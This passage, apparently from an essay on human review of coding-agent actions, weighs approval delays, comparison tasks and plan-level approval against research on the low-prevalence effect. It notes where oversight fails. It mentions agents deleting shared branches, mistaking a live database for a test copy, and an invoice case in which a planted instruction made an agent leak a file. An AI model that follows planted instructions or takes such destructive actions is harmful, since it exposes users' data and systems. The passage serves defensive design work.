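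A delay before the approve button works gives reviewers time to check the action but no reason to do so, and they can look at another window while they wait. With a five-second delay on each of 200 prompts, someone who approves them all unread would lose up to 17 minutes a day and might switch the prompts off. Delaying only deletions would take little time and might prevent a few accidental clicks, but the search experiments give no reason to expect a larger benefit.

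### Comparing actions instead of judging each one

Another remedy is to replace the yes-or-no question with a comparison. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. A coding agent could similarly collect ten actions and ask the user which one looks most dangerous.

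But people always pick an item, so nearly every pick is a false alarm when targets are rare. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether their pick really was a target, the effect came back. Asking users to pick the most dangerous of ten actions might still make them read all ten, but they would then have to decide whether to deny it, as usual.

### Approving whole plans

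Some agents can present a plan for approval before they start work. If a job takes 50 actions and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, about 5% of jobs contain at least one harmful action, so a much larger share of decisions involve harm when the reviewer approves plans instead of single actions. The developer with 1,000 prompts a week would read 20 plans instead. At two minutes per plan, that would take 40 minutes, compared with more than four hours for the individual prompts.

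Reviewing an agent's plan helps only with harm that the plan reveals. If a quarter of harmful actions are visible in the plan, even a perfect reviewer stops at most a quarter of them. A plan is likely to show that an agent intends to delete a shared branch, but it can't show that the agent will later mistake a live database for a test copy or follow an instruction it hasn't read yet.

None of the experiments above compared approving plans with approving single actions. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but rejection rates alone don't give the hit rate for either. In the invoice example, the user could have read the plan carefully and rightly approved it, because the planted instruction arrived only after the agent had started work. Stopping that leak would have required checking the file when the agent asked to send it.
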